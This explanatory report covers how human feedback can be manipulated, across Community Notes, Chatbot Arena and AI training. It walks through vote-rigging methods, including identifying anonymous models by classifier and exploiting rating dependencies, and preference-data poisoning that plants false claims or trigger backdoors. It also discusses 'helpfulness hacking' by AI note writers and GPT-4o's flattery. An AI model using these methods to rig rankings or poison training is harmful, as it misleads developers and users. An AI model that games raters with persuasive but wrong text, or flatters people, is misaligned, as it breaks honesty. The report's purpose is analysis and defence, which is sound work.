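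A system that looks for coordination will also catch some honest people. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 raters belong to a brigade, and a detector catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging 2% of everyone else. It will flag 198 honest raters, more than twice the number of brigaders it catches. If the honest people it flags mostly share a minority view, removing their votes could create a new bias.

Political organisations also coordinate openly. A DNC guide invites volunteers to join "bump groups" that boost campaign posts on X, Facebook and Instagram, though it doesn't mention rating Community Notes. The volunteers presumably believe in what they are promoting, so people who coordinate can still be sincere.

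Coordinated users can also be right. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of Taylor Swift fans who reported non-consensual pornographic deepfakes of her on X. A reviewer can remove those images and leave up the criticism that Weibo fans reported, because the reviewer judges the post regardless of who reported it. If votes decide the outcome instead, the platform has to choose whose votes to count.

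## Can bad votes distort chatbot rankings and trained models?

Anyone can vote on Chatbot Arena (renamed Arena in January 2026), including people who want to promote a particular model. By 11 April 2026, its text leaderboard had 5.78 million votes on 339 models, according to *Chatbot Arena Explicado* (2026), a guide by the chatbot vendor Messenger Bot. Sacra's *Arena owns model feedback loop* reports 82 million votes by June, presumably because it counts much more than the text leaderboard.

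### How blind votes become a ranking

Arena reveals the two models' names only after a visitor votes for one answer or declares a tie. Votes cast after that don't count, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Hiding the names stops people from voting for a favourite brand. It is also the main defence against cheating, because someone who wants to promote a model doesn't know which answer to vote for.

A model's share of wins would be a poor score, since some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena instead fits Bradley-Terry strengths to all the votes at once and puts them on a scale borrowed from chess:

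P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the ratings of models A and B. A 100-point lead means A should win 64% of the time, and a 10-point lead means 51.4%. Telling a 10-point lead from a tie would take roughly 4,600 direct comparisons, so the order of closely rated models is often uncertain even when everyone votes honestly.

Arena fits all the ratings together, so a vote also affects models that weren't in the comparison. Suppose model A has won half of its comparisons with model B. If B starts beating model C more often, B's rating rises, and A's tends to rise with it.

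### Recognising a model from its answers

Hiding the models' names works only if voters can't recognise the models by their answers. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, trained simple classifiers on sample answers from 22 models. For most models, when the prompts were well chosen, a classifier could tell with more than 95% accuracy whether an answer came from that model. Guessing would have been right half the time.

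The researchers then added dishonest votes to an offline copy of the leaderboard with about 1.7 million real votes. Their simulated attacker voted only when it spotted the target model, which appeared in about one in every 64 comparisons.

| Change in rank | Votes for the target | Comparisons the attacker had to request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
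| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Moving a model up or down one place within the top five took fewer than 1,000 votes in six of the eight cases. The other two took 1,236 and 3,125, although Huang and colleagues write that moving a model one place takes fewer than 1,000.

The published vote counts probably make the attack look more accurate than it would be. They seem to leave out mistaken votes, since they come to only about one vote per 64 comparisons. If the classifier mistakes 5% of other models' answers for the target's, it will raise a false alarm in nearly one comparison in ten, and the attacker would cast six or seven mistaken votes for every correct one.

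Defences can make each comparison expensive for an attacker. Huang and colleagues estimated that attacking an unprotected site would cost about $440, nearly all of it for building the classifier. If the site ignored repeated prompts, the attacker would have to spend about $2.20 on a new prompt and classifier for each comparison, and moving a model from fifth to first place would cost about $450,000. This defence is less effective against a company promoting its own model, because the company can recognise its model's answers more easily than an outsider can.

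The researchers told Arena about the weakness in August 2024 and worked with its operators on defences. The site already detected bots and limited how often people could vote, and the operators were adding logins and more bot checks. They said at the time that they knew of no real attempt to manipulate the ranking.

### Raising a model without voting for it

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) simulates an attacker who exploits how Arena's ratings depend on one another. The attacker votes in every comparison, choosing whichever result indirectly helps the favoured model most.

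Min and colleagues also used about 1.7 million past votes, covering 129 models. When the attacker knew every model's identity, 20,000 votes raised six smaller open models by about 10 places on average. Voting only when the favoured model appeared raised them by about four. The paper says hundreds of votes can be enough to improve a ranking. But the 10-place rise took an average of 2,000 votes per place, so hundreds are presumably enough only when the next model is slightly ahead. These votes correspond to the comparisons in Huang and colleagues' table, not to the much smaller number of votes for the target.

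The method still raised the favoured model four to six places when the attacker couldn't identify the models in half of the comparisons, and five or six places when the favoured model never appeared.

In a more realistic test, the attacker had to use a classifier to identify models, and it was right about 79% of the time. An attacker with the full voting history moved a model up about five places, and one who could see only the public ratings moved it up three. But this test used 25 models and about 23,000 real votes, so each false vote had more weight than it would among millions of votes.

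Min and colleagues also tested defences. A check for unusual voters caught some attackers, but those who mixed in ordinary-looking votes mostly went undetected and remained almost as effective. Another defence discards votes in which a clear favourite loses. The strictest version cut the attackers' gain from about 10 places to six or seven, but it could also distort honest results. If one model beats another 75% of the time, the filter would delete every honest vote for the weaker model, and the stronger one would appear never to lose.

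### Careless votes and honest disagreement

A ranking can also go wrong without an attacker. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) treated 55,000 real Arena votes as correct, then corrupted some of them. When they replaced 10% of the votes with random ones, one of three test models rose five places, another fell five, and the third did not move. When they instead used hostile votes that always favoured the model being tested, all three rose at least four places.

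Hostile votes have a larger effect than random votes because they all push the same way. Suppose a model wins 40% of its comparisons. If 10% of the votes become random, its share rises to 41%, a gain of about 7 points on Arena's scale. If those votes all go to the model instead, its share rises to 46%, a gain of about 42 points. Even small gains can change a model's rank, because many models have similar ratings. In an experiment reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), four other models ranked between two entries that were 17 points apart.

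Careless votes are hard to remove because careful people disagree too. Zhao and colleagues had four computer science students judge answers to open-ended questions, with clear guidelines and unlimited time. Their agreement scores for qualities such as reasoning and writing style ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A filter that removed people for disagreeing with others would also remove many careful voters.

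Zhao and colleagues also tested whether automated votes could get through on the live site. In October 2024 they used a program to submit 100 queries and got past the bot checks. They voted "tie" every time to avoid favouring a model.

### Testing 27 versions before a launch

Companies can also gain an advantage even when every vote is honest. Singh and colleagues examined about 2 million comparisons and found that Arena let companies test several versions of a model privately, then publish the score of the one they chose. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

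Publishing only the best of several scores rewards luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052. Arena replied, correctly, that the margins of error, around 20 points either way, overlapped. But a company could still publish the higher score. If it tested 27 identical copies with that margin of error, the best would score about 20 points too high on average.

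Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking toward zero as new votes arrive. This is compatible with the 20-point figure, because more votes make each score less dependent on luck. The simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* is less useful because it gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. As Arena objected, the result also depends on how much the researchers assumed scores would vary.

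If the versions really differ, new votes won't remove all of the advantage of choosing the best-scoring one. Singh and colleagues also submitted two versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models between them. Arena argues that finding the best version is a legitimate use of testing. That is reasonable if voters reward quality, but a company can also select the version whose style voters like, and Meta tuned its Llama 4 entry to please voters.

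The two sides also disagreed about who benefits from the votes. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the data. Arena replied that open models had 40.9%, not 8.8%. Most of the gap between those two figures comes from how "open" is defined. Singh and colleagues counted fully open-source models (8.9%) separately from models with downloadable weights (29.7%), and the two add up to 38.6%.

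Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters models in the ranking, and Arena sells evaluations to the companies it ranks.

### Arena's current rules

Arena has adopted some of the proposed safeguards. In September 2025, it began removing votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. It also began marking a privately tested model's score as "preliminary" until enough people had voted on the model after its release. In January 2026, it introduced more consistent filters for answers that reveal a model's identity.

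According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model needs at least 1,000 votes before it appears in the ranking. A company that offers a model on Arena before its general release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model, which addresses the problem with Llama 4. But companies can still privately test several versions and get the results, although Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score.

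New models may be the easiest to manipulate, because they start with few honest votes and can appear more often. Two of the models in Zhao and colleagues' live test supplied 20% of the answers and were released two days later. The April 2026 version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still let new and leading models appear more often. The current version mentions only unspecified adjustments.

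All the attack experiments predate these changes, so their vote counts don't show what an attack would take today.

### When false feedback enters training

Votes on a leaderboard can also influence what companies build. LMArena has told its users that their preferences "have already changed how models are trained", and it shares conversations with companies whose unreleased models it tests. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. As Arena noted, that test uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the live ranking might not improve as much.

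*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a single user's feedback could change what a model tells everyone else. The simulated user could write prompts and rate answers, but couldn't edit the answers or the training data. The user wrote prompts that sometimes led the model to give a false answer, then upvoted that answer. The researchers then trained the model on these ratings mixed with ordinary preference data.

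The trained model repeated the false claims in new contexts. It described an invented animal called a "wag" as real, presented fake financial news and wrote less secure code. This is data poisoning, in which someone deliberately supplies misleading data to change a model's behaviour. The attack worked with two training methods that skip the reward model, one using single ratings and the other using pairs.

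The highest success rates come from an easier version of the attack, in which the researchers put false examples directly into the training data. The model then chose the false answer in 97% of multiple-choice trials and gave it in 93% of open-ended ones, which the researchers describe as an upper bound. The false examples made up 10% of a set of 2,000. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely fell, from 63.2% to 62.9%, so a developer who checked only such scores would have missed the problem.

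Hillel and colleagues ran their main experiments on Zephyr-7B, a small open model, with checks on another, Qwen 2.5-7B. They also tested whether GPT-5 would produce the false answers when prompted, but they didn't retrain it. The study shows a weakness in methods of training on feedback, but it doesn't show that one user can change ChatGPT.

### How much false feedback is enough?

One user is unlikely to supply 10% of the ratings on a large service, but could do so on a small one. On Google's internal coding assistant, for example, one person could have supplied half the ratings in nine weeks of logs by rating about 200 answers.

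A small share of bad votes can also be enough if they concentrate on a subject that few other people rate. Suppose a company has 100,000 comparisons, of which 300 concern a particular medicine, and raters prefer the accurate answer in 270 of them. An attacker who adds 241 false preferences creates a majority for the inaccurate answer on that subject, with 0.24% of the data. The model's answers may not change, because what it learned elsewhere may still favour accuracy. People who coordinate their ratings on a Community Note have a similar advantage when the note has few other ratings.

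Experiments have found effects at similarly low shares. In 2024, Baumgärtner and colleagues made language models mention a chosen name favourably or unfavourably by adding false preferences equal to 1–5% of the original data. The same year, Pathmanathan and colleagues corrupted as little as 0.5% of preference data to make a model misbehave when a prompt contained a trigger. They attacked a method that trains directly on preference pairs, whereas earlier attacks on training with a reward model had needed at least 4%. These attackers had more control than an ordinary user, so their percentages don't show how many thumbs-up clicks an attack would take.

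The number of false ratings may also matter more than their share. Hillel and colleagues cite research by Souly and colleagues in which the number of malicious examples mattered more than their proportion of the training data. If that holds for feedback, a company can't rely on honest ratings to dilute a fixed number of false ones.

*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) studies how few preferences a dishonest annotator would have to reverse to poison a model's alignment. In the simpler case it analyses, the reward model computes a weighted sum of a fixed set of features. The annotators' choices affect the weights only through one total for each feature.

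If length is the only feature, reversing one preference between answers that differ by 1,000 words changes the total as much as reversing ten between answers that differ by 100 words. An attacker can therefore get the same reward model with fewer reversals by choosing influential pairs. The reduction is greatest when there are many more comparisons than features.

Kusaka and colleagues analyse a worst case in which the attacker can see the whole labelled dataset. In their theory, the attacker can also set the proportion of raters who prefer each answer, while a real annotator can only choose one answer. A company can make the attack harder by not letting annotators see the full dataset or choose which pairs they judge.

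### Have attackers tried this on real systems?

None of these studies documents a successful attack on a deployed chatbot's feedback. OpenAI attributed GPT-4o's flattery to its own changes in training, not to attackers. There is little evidence of manipulation on leaderboards either. Pertsch (2026), in *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena*, reports some evidence of manipulation on a robotics benchmark but does not say whether it involved votes.

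Attacks on Gmail's spam filter are a clearer precedent. Google's Elie Bursztein wrote in 2018 that spammers had tried to mislead the filter by reporting large amounts of spam as "not spam". Google had seen at least four large attempts between late 2017 and early 2018. So people will attack a model through its feedback when they can profit from doing so, and chatbots that recommend products create a similar incentive.

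Successful attacks on chatbots could also be harder to notice than brigading on a platform. A false flag affects one post, whose author can usually see that it has gone, but a false preference can change a chatbot's other answers, and users have no earlier ones to compare them with. A moderator can restore a post as soon as someone spots the mistake, but a developer has to find the false ratings among the honest ones, then retrain the model or return to an older version.

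## What happens when AI writes the notes that people rate?

Community Notes gives outsiders a large public record of human feedback on AI text, which chatbot companies seldom provide. Since September 2025, X has let AI models propose notes, which volunteers rate alongside notes written by people.

### Fifty practice notes and a quota

Anyone with an X account and a verified email address and phone number can apply to run an AI writer, as long as the account isn't already a contributor. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, say an automated entrance test checks the applicant's 50 most recent practice notes. At least 95% of those notes must have working links, and a classifier must find no harassment or abuse in at least 98%.

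The last check uses ClaimOpinion, a small model trained on past ratings, to predict whether people will think a note addresses the post's claim without adding an opinion. At least 30% of the practice notes must score higher than the lowest-scoring fifth of published notes, and no more than 30% may score as low as the lowest-scoring twentieth. For a typical batch of published notes, those shares would be 80% and 5%, so the requirements are fairly low. None of the checks tests whether a note is true, and a working link can lead to a page that doesn't support the note.

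By mid-2026, 65 accounts had started the process and 32 had submitted notes for volunteers to rate. Only five had failed the ClaimOpinion check. Most of the others either never submitted 50 notes or passed and then published nothing.

An admitted writer's daily quota depends on its hit rate:

h = (H − N) / (H + N + U)

H is the number of a writer's recent notes that reached helpful status, N is the number rated not helpful, and U is the number still undecided. One version of the calculation leaves out undecided notes with fewer than 10 ratings, to avoid penalizing writers for choosing posts that few people see. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, 15% allows 200, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. If raters reject eight of a writer's last ten decided notes, the daily quota drops to two.

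Writers who please raters also get access to more posts. The smallest feed has about 430 posts a day, each with note requests from several users. The largest has more than 24,000 and includes posts with much weaker signals of demand, such as one user asking Grok whether a claim is true. Posts in the largest feed are typically about three hours old, compared with ten hours in the smallest, so writers with access to it can respond sooner.

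### How X's own writer saves ratings

The largest user of this interface is X itself, through the Community Writer, the two-model system mentioned at the start. The system is designed to avoid wasting volunteers' time. One model predicts which posts will get a helpful note and skips those that too few people are likely to see. Other models reject weak drafts. After submission, another model checks the incoming ratings every minute and deletes notes that will probably fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

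Over 28 days in June 2026, the Community Writer produced about 240,000 drafts and submitted notes in about 40,000 cases. About 3,600 of those notes reached helpful status. Miller and colleagues report that it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that reached helpful status, while receiving 22% of all ratings. It therefore produced nearly four times as many helpful notes per rating as everyone else combined.

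Early deletion contributes to this efficiency because a deleted note stops collecting ratings. It could also give the first few raters too much power. The deletion model takes raters' viewpoints into account, but a small group that rates a new note quickly might still get it withdrawn before most people see it.

### From hobbyists to X

AI's share of published notes grew quickly. In late 2025, CJR reported that eight AI accounts were writing 5–10% of the notes shown to the public each day. Indicator reported that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of them in the first three weeks of May 2026. It described the people behind AI writers as a small group of hobbyists and researchers.

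Most of the AI notes came from X. The company disclosed its role through the Community Writer paper, its code and a thread by one of its engineers. DiResta (2026) reports in *Briefing* that X's six accounts wrote more than 90% of all AI notes in September, and 55% of all notes that reached helpful status.

X's accounts seem to owe this position mainly to the number of notes they write, not to unusually good notes. Including the notes they deleted, about 9% of their notes reached helpful status, a rate similar to that of other leading AI writers and lower than that of some of the most prolific humans. Miller and colleagues stress that the Community Writer uses the same public interface and faces the same quotas as its competitors. But X can run its own models and search its own posts for free, while an outsider has to pay for Grok or for access to X's data.

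Volunteers still decide which notes appear, but X's models now write many of the notes they vote on. This matters even if X has no political aim, because a mistake that one model repeats can affect a large share of the proposed notes, whereas thousands of human writers have blind spots that differ from person to person.

DiResta also built an AI writer to correct rumours about the midterms, which she describes in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026). Community Notes require a source, but many state and local government websites block automated visitors, so the bot often has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker repeats what an election official has already published. Accurate, neutral wording didn't guarantee approval. Other AI writers had submitted notes on the Los Angeles ballot rumour, and those stayed hidden too because raters disagreed.

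### Are 304 ratings better than 908?

The most favourable comparison between AI and human writers is *AI Writers on Community Notes*, from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank. It covers September 2025 to March 2026, when 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes, or 7.4% of the total. It counts a note as successful if the note reached helpful status.

| | AI notes | Human notes |
| --- | --- | --- |
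| Reached helpful status | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Reached helpful status, among decided notes | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Ratings per note | 55 | 81 |
| Ratings per successful note | 304 | 908 |
| Median time to a decision | 6.0 hours | 6.3 hours |

The figures of 304 and 908 are the total ratings each group received divided by its number of successful notes. The totals include ratings on failed notes and ratings that arrived after publication, so the figures are much higher than the number of ratings a note needs, which is about 10. AI's threefold advantage comes from a success rate twice as high and about a third fewer ratings per note. Fewer ratings may mean that raters agreed sooner, or just that fewer people saw the notes.

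The comparison also favours AI because about 18% of human notes argued that a post was not misleading. X never publishes such notes, and AI writers can't submit them. Leaving them out would raise the human success rate to as much as 10.8%.

Deletions may also make AI writers' records look better than they are, because a note withdrawn before raters can reject it isn't counted among decided notes. It isn't clear how many AI writers did this during the seven months, but the practice could help explain why the study's 18% is twice the 9% that DiResta found for X's accounts after counting deletions.

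The difference in time to a decision was not statistically significant. Both medians measure time from the note's submission, not from the original post, so they don't show which group's corrections reached readers sooner.

Raters who liked AI notes most often said the notes addressed the claim directly, and they praised the sources more often than they did for human notes. Raters who disliked AI notes most often called them unnecessary, a reason given in 50.6% of "not helpful" ratings of AI notes and 42.4% of those of human notes. For example, one AI writer correctly wrote that a public figure was at a security conference in Germany, but the post was about the discussion there.

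### The same posts, and then the same raters

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), Li and Bakker make a fairer comparison. They ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Here, a higher share of the human notes reached helpful status (18.0%, compared with 13.1% of the AI notes).

That human success rate is about twice the 8.9% that the R Street Institute found for human notes in general. Notes therefore seem more likely to succeed on the posts that AI writers receive and choose to annotate, probably because users have already asked for notes on those posts. The choice of posts could explain much of the AI advantage in the seven-month study.

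The raw result on posts with both human and AI notes is unfair to AI because its notes often came later. AI writers had to wait for users to request a note, and 66% of the human notes on these posts came first. Human notes had a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for AI notes. The scoring formula penalizes notes with few ratings, so a late note can score worse than an equally good early one.

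To remove this handicap, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes then scored 0.21 on average and human notes 0.18. The preference for AI notes was slight. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, the two ratings tied 71% of the time, and the AI note was rated higher in 54% of the remaining cases.

Left-leaning and neutral raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes on a scale from 0 to 1, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. AI notes may therefore do less to bridge the two sides than their overall popularity suggests.

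### Training a writer on its ratings

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025), several of whom are on the Community Notes team, propose training AI note writers on the community's judgements. Their method, reinforcement learning from community feedback, changes the reward used in RLHF. A reward model would predict how different types of rater would judge a draft. The bridging formula would combine those predictions into a helpfulness score, and training would favour drafts that score well.

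Suppose the model predicts average ratings of 0.9 from one side and 0.5 from the other. Under the simplified calculation used earlier, without penalties, the reward is the average of the two minus 0.17, or 0.53. If a revision raises the second side's predicted rating to 0.6, the reward rises to 0.58, whether the revision added a better source or just sounded more reasonable.

Li and colleagues call this danger "helpfulness hacking". If ratings don't track accuracy perfectly, a model could learn to write persuasive notes that seem neutral but are wrong. Bridging offers little protection if raters on both sides trust a polished note with several links. Li and colleagues also warn that notes could converge on a bland, inoffensive style, and suggest rewarding some originality as well as predicted approval.

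X has already applied part of the idea in the Community Writer, which uses a specially trained version of Grok, though Miller and colleagues don't explain how the training reward was calculated. The quota and the deletion model also favour whatever raters approve.

Some evidence suggests that AI notes inform readers as well as please raters. Li and Bakker matched the notes' links to ratings by Media Bias/Fact Check, a service that grades news sites. On its factual reporting scale of 0 to 5, sites cited by AI notes averaged 3.48 and those cited by human notes averaged 3.21. The service covered only 58% of the AI notes' links and 38% of the human notes' links, partly because people often cited posts on X. Raters have also stopped some errors, including the false note about the Boston crowd video. CJR traced that note to an AI writer.

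But the AI notes' advantage was in features raters can see quickly. Raters were less likely to call AI notes biased or speculative, but they marked them "incorrect" about as often as human notes (24.0% and 22.6% of critical ratings, not a significant difference), so higher approval doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy.

Neither result tests the training proposal, because Li and Bakker guided their writer with instructions instead of training it on ratings. The X team's June evaluation measured approval, speed and the use of ratings, but not whether the notes were true. X could run a direct test, since the Community Writer was allowed to submit notes from both of its models on a random 10% of posts. Independent fact-checkers could check those pairs for errors without knowing which model wrote each note. If the model with extra training won more approval but made more errors, that would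 be good evidence of helpfulness hacking.

### Too few writers or too few careful raters?

The first argument for AI writers is the shortage of human ones. The number of human writers mostly fell during 2025, according to Indicator. AI has added notes to posts where people had written none. In June 2026, 42% of posts with a helpful note had no note by a human, while 30% had none by AI. Miller and colleagues report that the daily number of notes reaching helpful status rose by 86% in the year after AI began writing notes.

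They describe AI notes as an addition to human work, but the totals suggest that human output has fallen. For every 100 notes people published daily before the change, 186 are now published daily. X's accounts write 55% of them, which leaves at most 84 written by people, at least 16% fewer than before. People may have stopped writing because AI had already written the notes, or the earlier decline may have continued. Raters may also be spending time on AI notes that they would otherwise have spent on human ones.

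Writing more notes doesn't help if people don't rate them. Among undecided notes in June, 54% had fewer than 10 ratings, so they had almost no chance of publication. The other 46% had enough ratings, but the raters didn't agree, and writing notes faster won't fix that. But DiResta finds that the share of notes waiting for more ratings, now 88%, has been fairly stable for three years, so by that measure AI writers haven't made the backlog worse.

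The R Street Institute argues that X should send raters to notes by writers with good records. It estimates that rating 7,040 neglected AI notes would lead to about 6,200 more published notes. The estimate assumes that neglected notes are as good as those that attracted ratings. But volunteers can skip notes they don't find helpful, so a lack of ratings may be a sign of a weak note.

X ran into the same shortage when it tried to get more detailed feedback. In February 2026 it introduced Collaborative Notes, which Grok drafts and then revises using volunteers' written suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examined 19,146 versions of these notes. Revision raised their scores, and Grok was much more likely to adopt criticism of a source than a value judgement. Yet only 1.8% of Collaborative Notes reached helpful status, compared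 with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human notes.

The median Collaborative Note had five raters, compared with 12 for other AI notes and 23 for human ones. Ratings also started over with each revision, and only 41% of the people who rated the first version returned for the second. Participants were mostly experienced raters, averaging 936 past ratings against 252 for raters of other notes, and their views were more polarised. The feature therefore required more effort from people who were already doing much of the work.

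AI has therefore eased the shortage of writers, but a shortage of ratings now limits how much its extra drafts can achieve. Careful ratings may be scarcer still. The R Street Institute found that AI notes had a median of 363 characters and an average of 2.2 links, compared with 245 characters and 1.4 links for human notes, so each one takes longer to check. Its cost estimates assumed 90 seconds per rating, which would leave about 40 seconds for each link in an average AI note, even if reading the post and the note took no time. X's public data record how people voted but not whether they opened a source, so a note that raters checked looks the same as one they merely found convincing.

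## Are public consultations about AI behaviour open to the same distortions?

In a public input process, people say what rules a model should follow instead of rating its answers. The organisers choose whom to invite, what to show them and how to condense what they write, so bias can enter before and after anyone votes.

### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

Anthropic has trained its Claude models partly with Constitutional AI, a method in which a model compares answers against written principles, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". The set of principles is called a constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 test by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) of whether members of the public could write one. CIP found Constitutional AI promising because it lets people understand a model's rules and contribute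 to them.

A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. The researchers screened out people who weren't familiar with generative AI, because trials without that filter had produced poor data. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), the request to participants was "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!"

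The consultation used Polis, an open-source platform on which participants vote on short statements written by others. They choose "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure", and can add their own statements. The software represents each person's votes as a row of numbers and uses these to place everyone on a two-dimensional map, with people who vote alike close together. It then divides the map into groups, in this case two. A published chart shows 708 people in one group and 386 in the other. The total of 1,094 is 92 more than the stated number of participants.

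Huang and colleagues ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, which multiplies the levels of agreement in the groups:

GAC = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

Suppose 99% of group A and 65% of group B agree with one statement, while 86% of each group agrees with another. With groups of the sizes in the chart, the first statement has slightly more support overall (87% against 86%), but it scores 0.64 and the second scores 0.74. Like the bridging algorithm in Community Notes, the rule favours statements that both groups accept.

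*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) criticises the process as a kind of majority rule, because principles that most participants chose would govern the model for everyone. Group-aware consensus only partly addresses this criticism. The lowest-scoring statement in the final constitution scored about 0.72, which a statement can reach if 85% of each group agrees. A minority of just under 15% spread across both groups can therefore lose every vote, however strongly its members feel.

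Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 per person. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and statements they considered irrelevant, leaving 275. Anthropic's existing constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so they took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. They then merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions.

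About half of the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. They performed almost identically in mathematics and general knowledge, but the model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. Its answers to political survey questions were 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of every political group than the other model's were, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often. The researchers had no direct measure of how well either model followed its constitution.

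The public model was an experiment, and Anthropic decided what to do with the results. In March 2024 it reported adding one principle from this research, on disability rights, to Claude 3's constitution. Anthropic staff led the writing of the January 2026 version, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), with feedback from external reviewers.

### Ten grants and a survey

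OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in deciding AI rules democratically. Each team had to involve at least 500 people and address questions such as whether a chatbot should give medical advice. OpenAI said the results would not be binding. It judged applicants partly on how they would handle trolling and fake accounts.

A committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts picked ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants. The teams used very different methods:

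- One team sampled 500 people to represent the US population and asked about divisive topics, such as how a chatbot should respond to someone seeking advice about abortion. As Meaning Alignment's *OpenAI x DFT* explains, the team compiled the values that participants considered wisest into a "moral graph".
- The Inclusive.AI team let people distribute voting tokens among statements, to record how strongly they felt.
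- The Collective Dialogues team held deliberation sessions and looked for guidelines that opposed groups would both support. Each of its US guidelines, including one on vaccine information, won over 72% support among Democrats, Independents and Republicans.

As an immediate result, OpenAI formed a new research team to build a system for using public input (OpenAI, *Democratic inputs to AI grant program*, 2024).

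The survey that followed, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), had a more direct effect on the company's Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their rankings, but didn't review the Model Spec itself. Participants had to be able to read English but could write in their own language.

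OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and reported that people agreed with the model about 80% of the time. This figure is hard to interpret. If it counts pairs of answers, two random rankings would agree 50% of the time. The reasoning model had learned from human preferences in earlier training, as OpenAI acknowledges, so it might agree with people even where the Model Spec gives little guidance. OpenAI could have checked this by having the model rank the answers without the Model Spec.

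Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI then reviewed internally. *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a summary by the software vendor LLMBase, describes the outcome. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. It declined to allow more political content tailored to particular people, despite substantial support from participants, and put off a decision on erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

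### What the companies asked in 2026

OpenAI's follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), published in January 2026, used the same participants' ratings of specific criteria for a good answer, such as "cite evidence from real-world pilots" for a question about universal basic income. Participants rated six ready-made criteria per prompt from −10 to +10 and could add their own. The result is a dataset for studying disagreement and comparing models, not a new set of rules.

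Anthropic has recently asked people more about their hopes and fears than about rules for Claude. For its Public Record survey, Anthropic (2026) had the polling company YouGov question 51,993 Americans in late 2025. It also invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to talk to an AI interviewer during one week in December, and 80,508 people took part (Anthropic, *What 81,000 people*). *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (Anthropic, 2026) describes discussions with scholars, clergy and philosophers from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. In July, Anthropic issued an open call, *Inviting hard questions* (2026), and promised to report what it does in response.

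### Who accepts the invitation

In The Public Record, 54% of Americans who use AI at work every day were worried about job losses, compared with 70% of people who don't use AI at all and 64% of everyone. If an open call to a chatbot's users attracted only daily users, it would understate the public's concern by about 10 points, even if every answer was honest.

Overrepresenting heavy AI users skews the results of some questions more than others. About 74% of people who use AI daily both at work and at home wanted the government involved in AI, almost the same as the 71% of the public who did. The same correction therefore wouldn't work for every result.

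Invited samples can have the same problem in a milder form. Some of OpenAI's grant teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI and more supportive of how models behaved. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that people also chose whether to join their study. Huang and colleagues screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, which presumably skewed their sample in the same direction. They didn't expect this to bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023, but the other 42% may have been unfamiliar with the subject.

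These studies show that recruitment changes the reported attitudes to AI, but not that it changes the rules people want. An optimist and a pessimist about AI may both want a chatbot to be honest, though they could easily disagree about whether it should give medical advice.

### Statements that were there first

Huang and colleagues started their consultation with 21 statements of their own, seven of them directly inspired by Anthropic's constitution. They think these 21 made little difference, because there were 275 statements by the end and mainly the first few voters would have seen the original ones.

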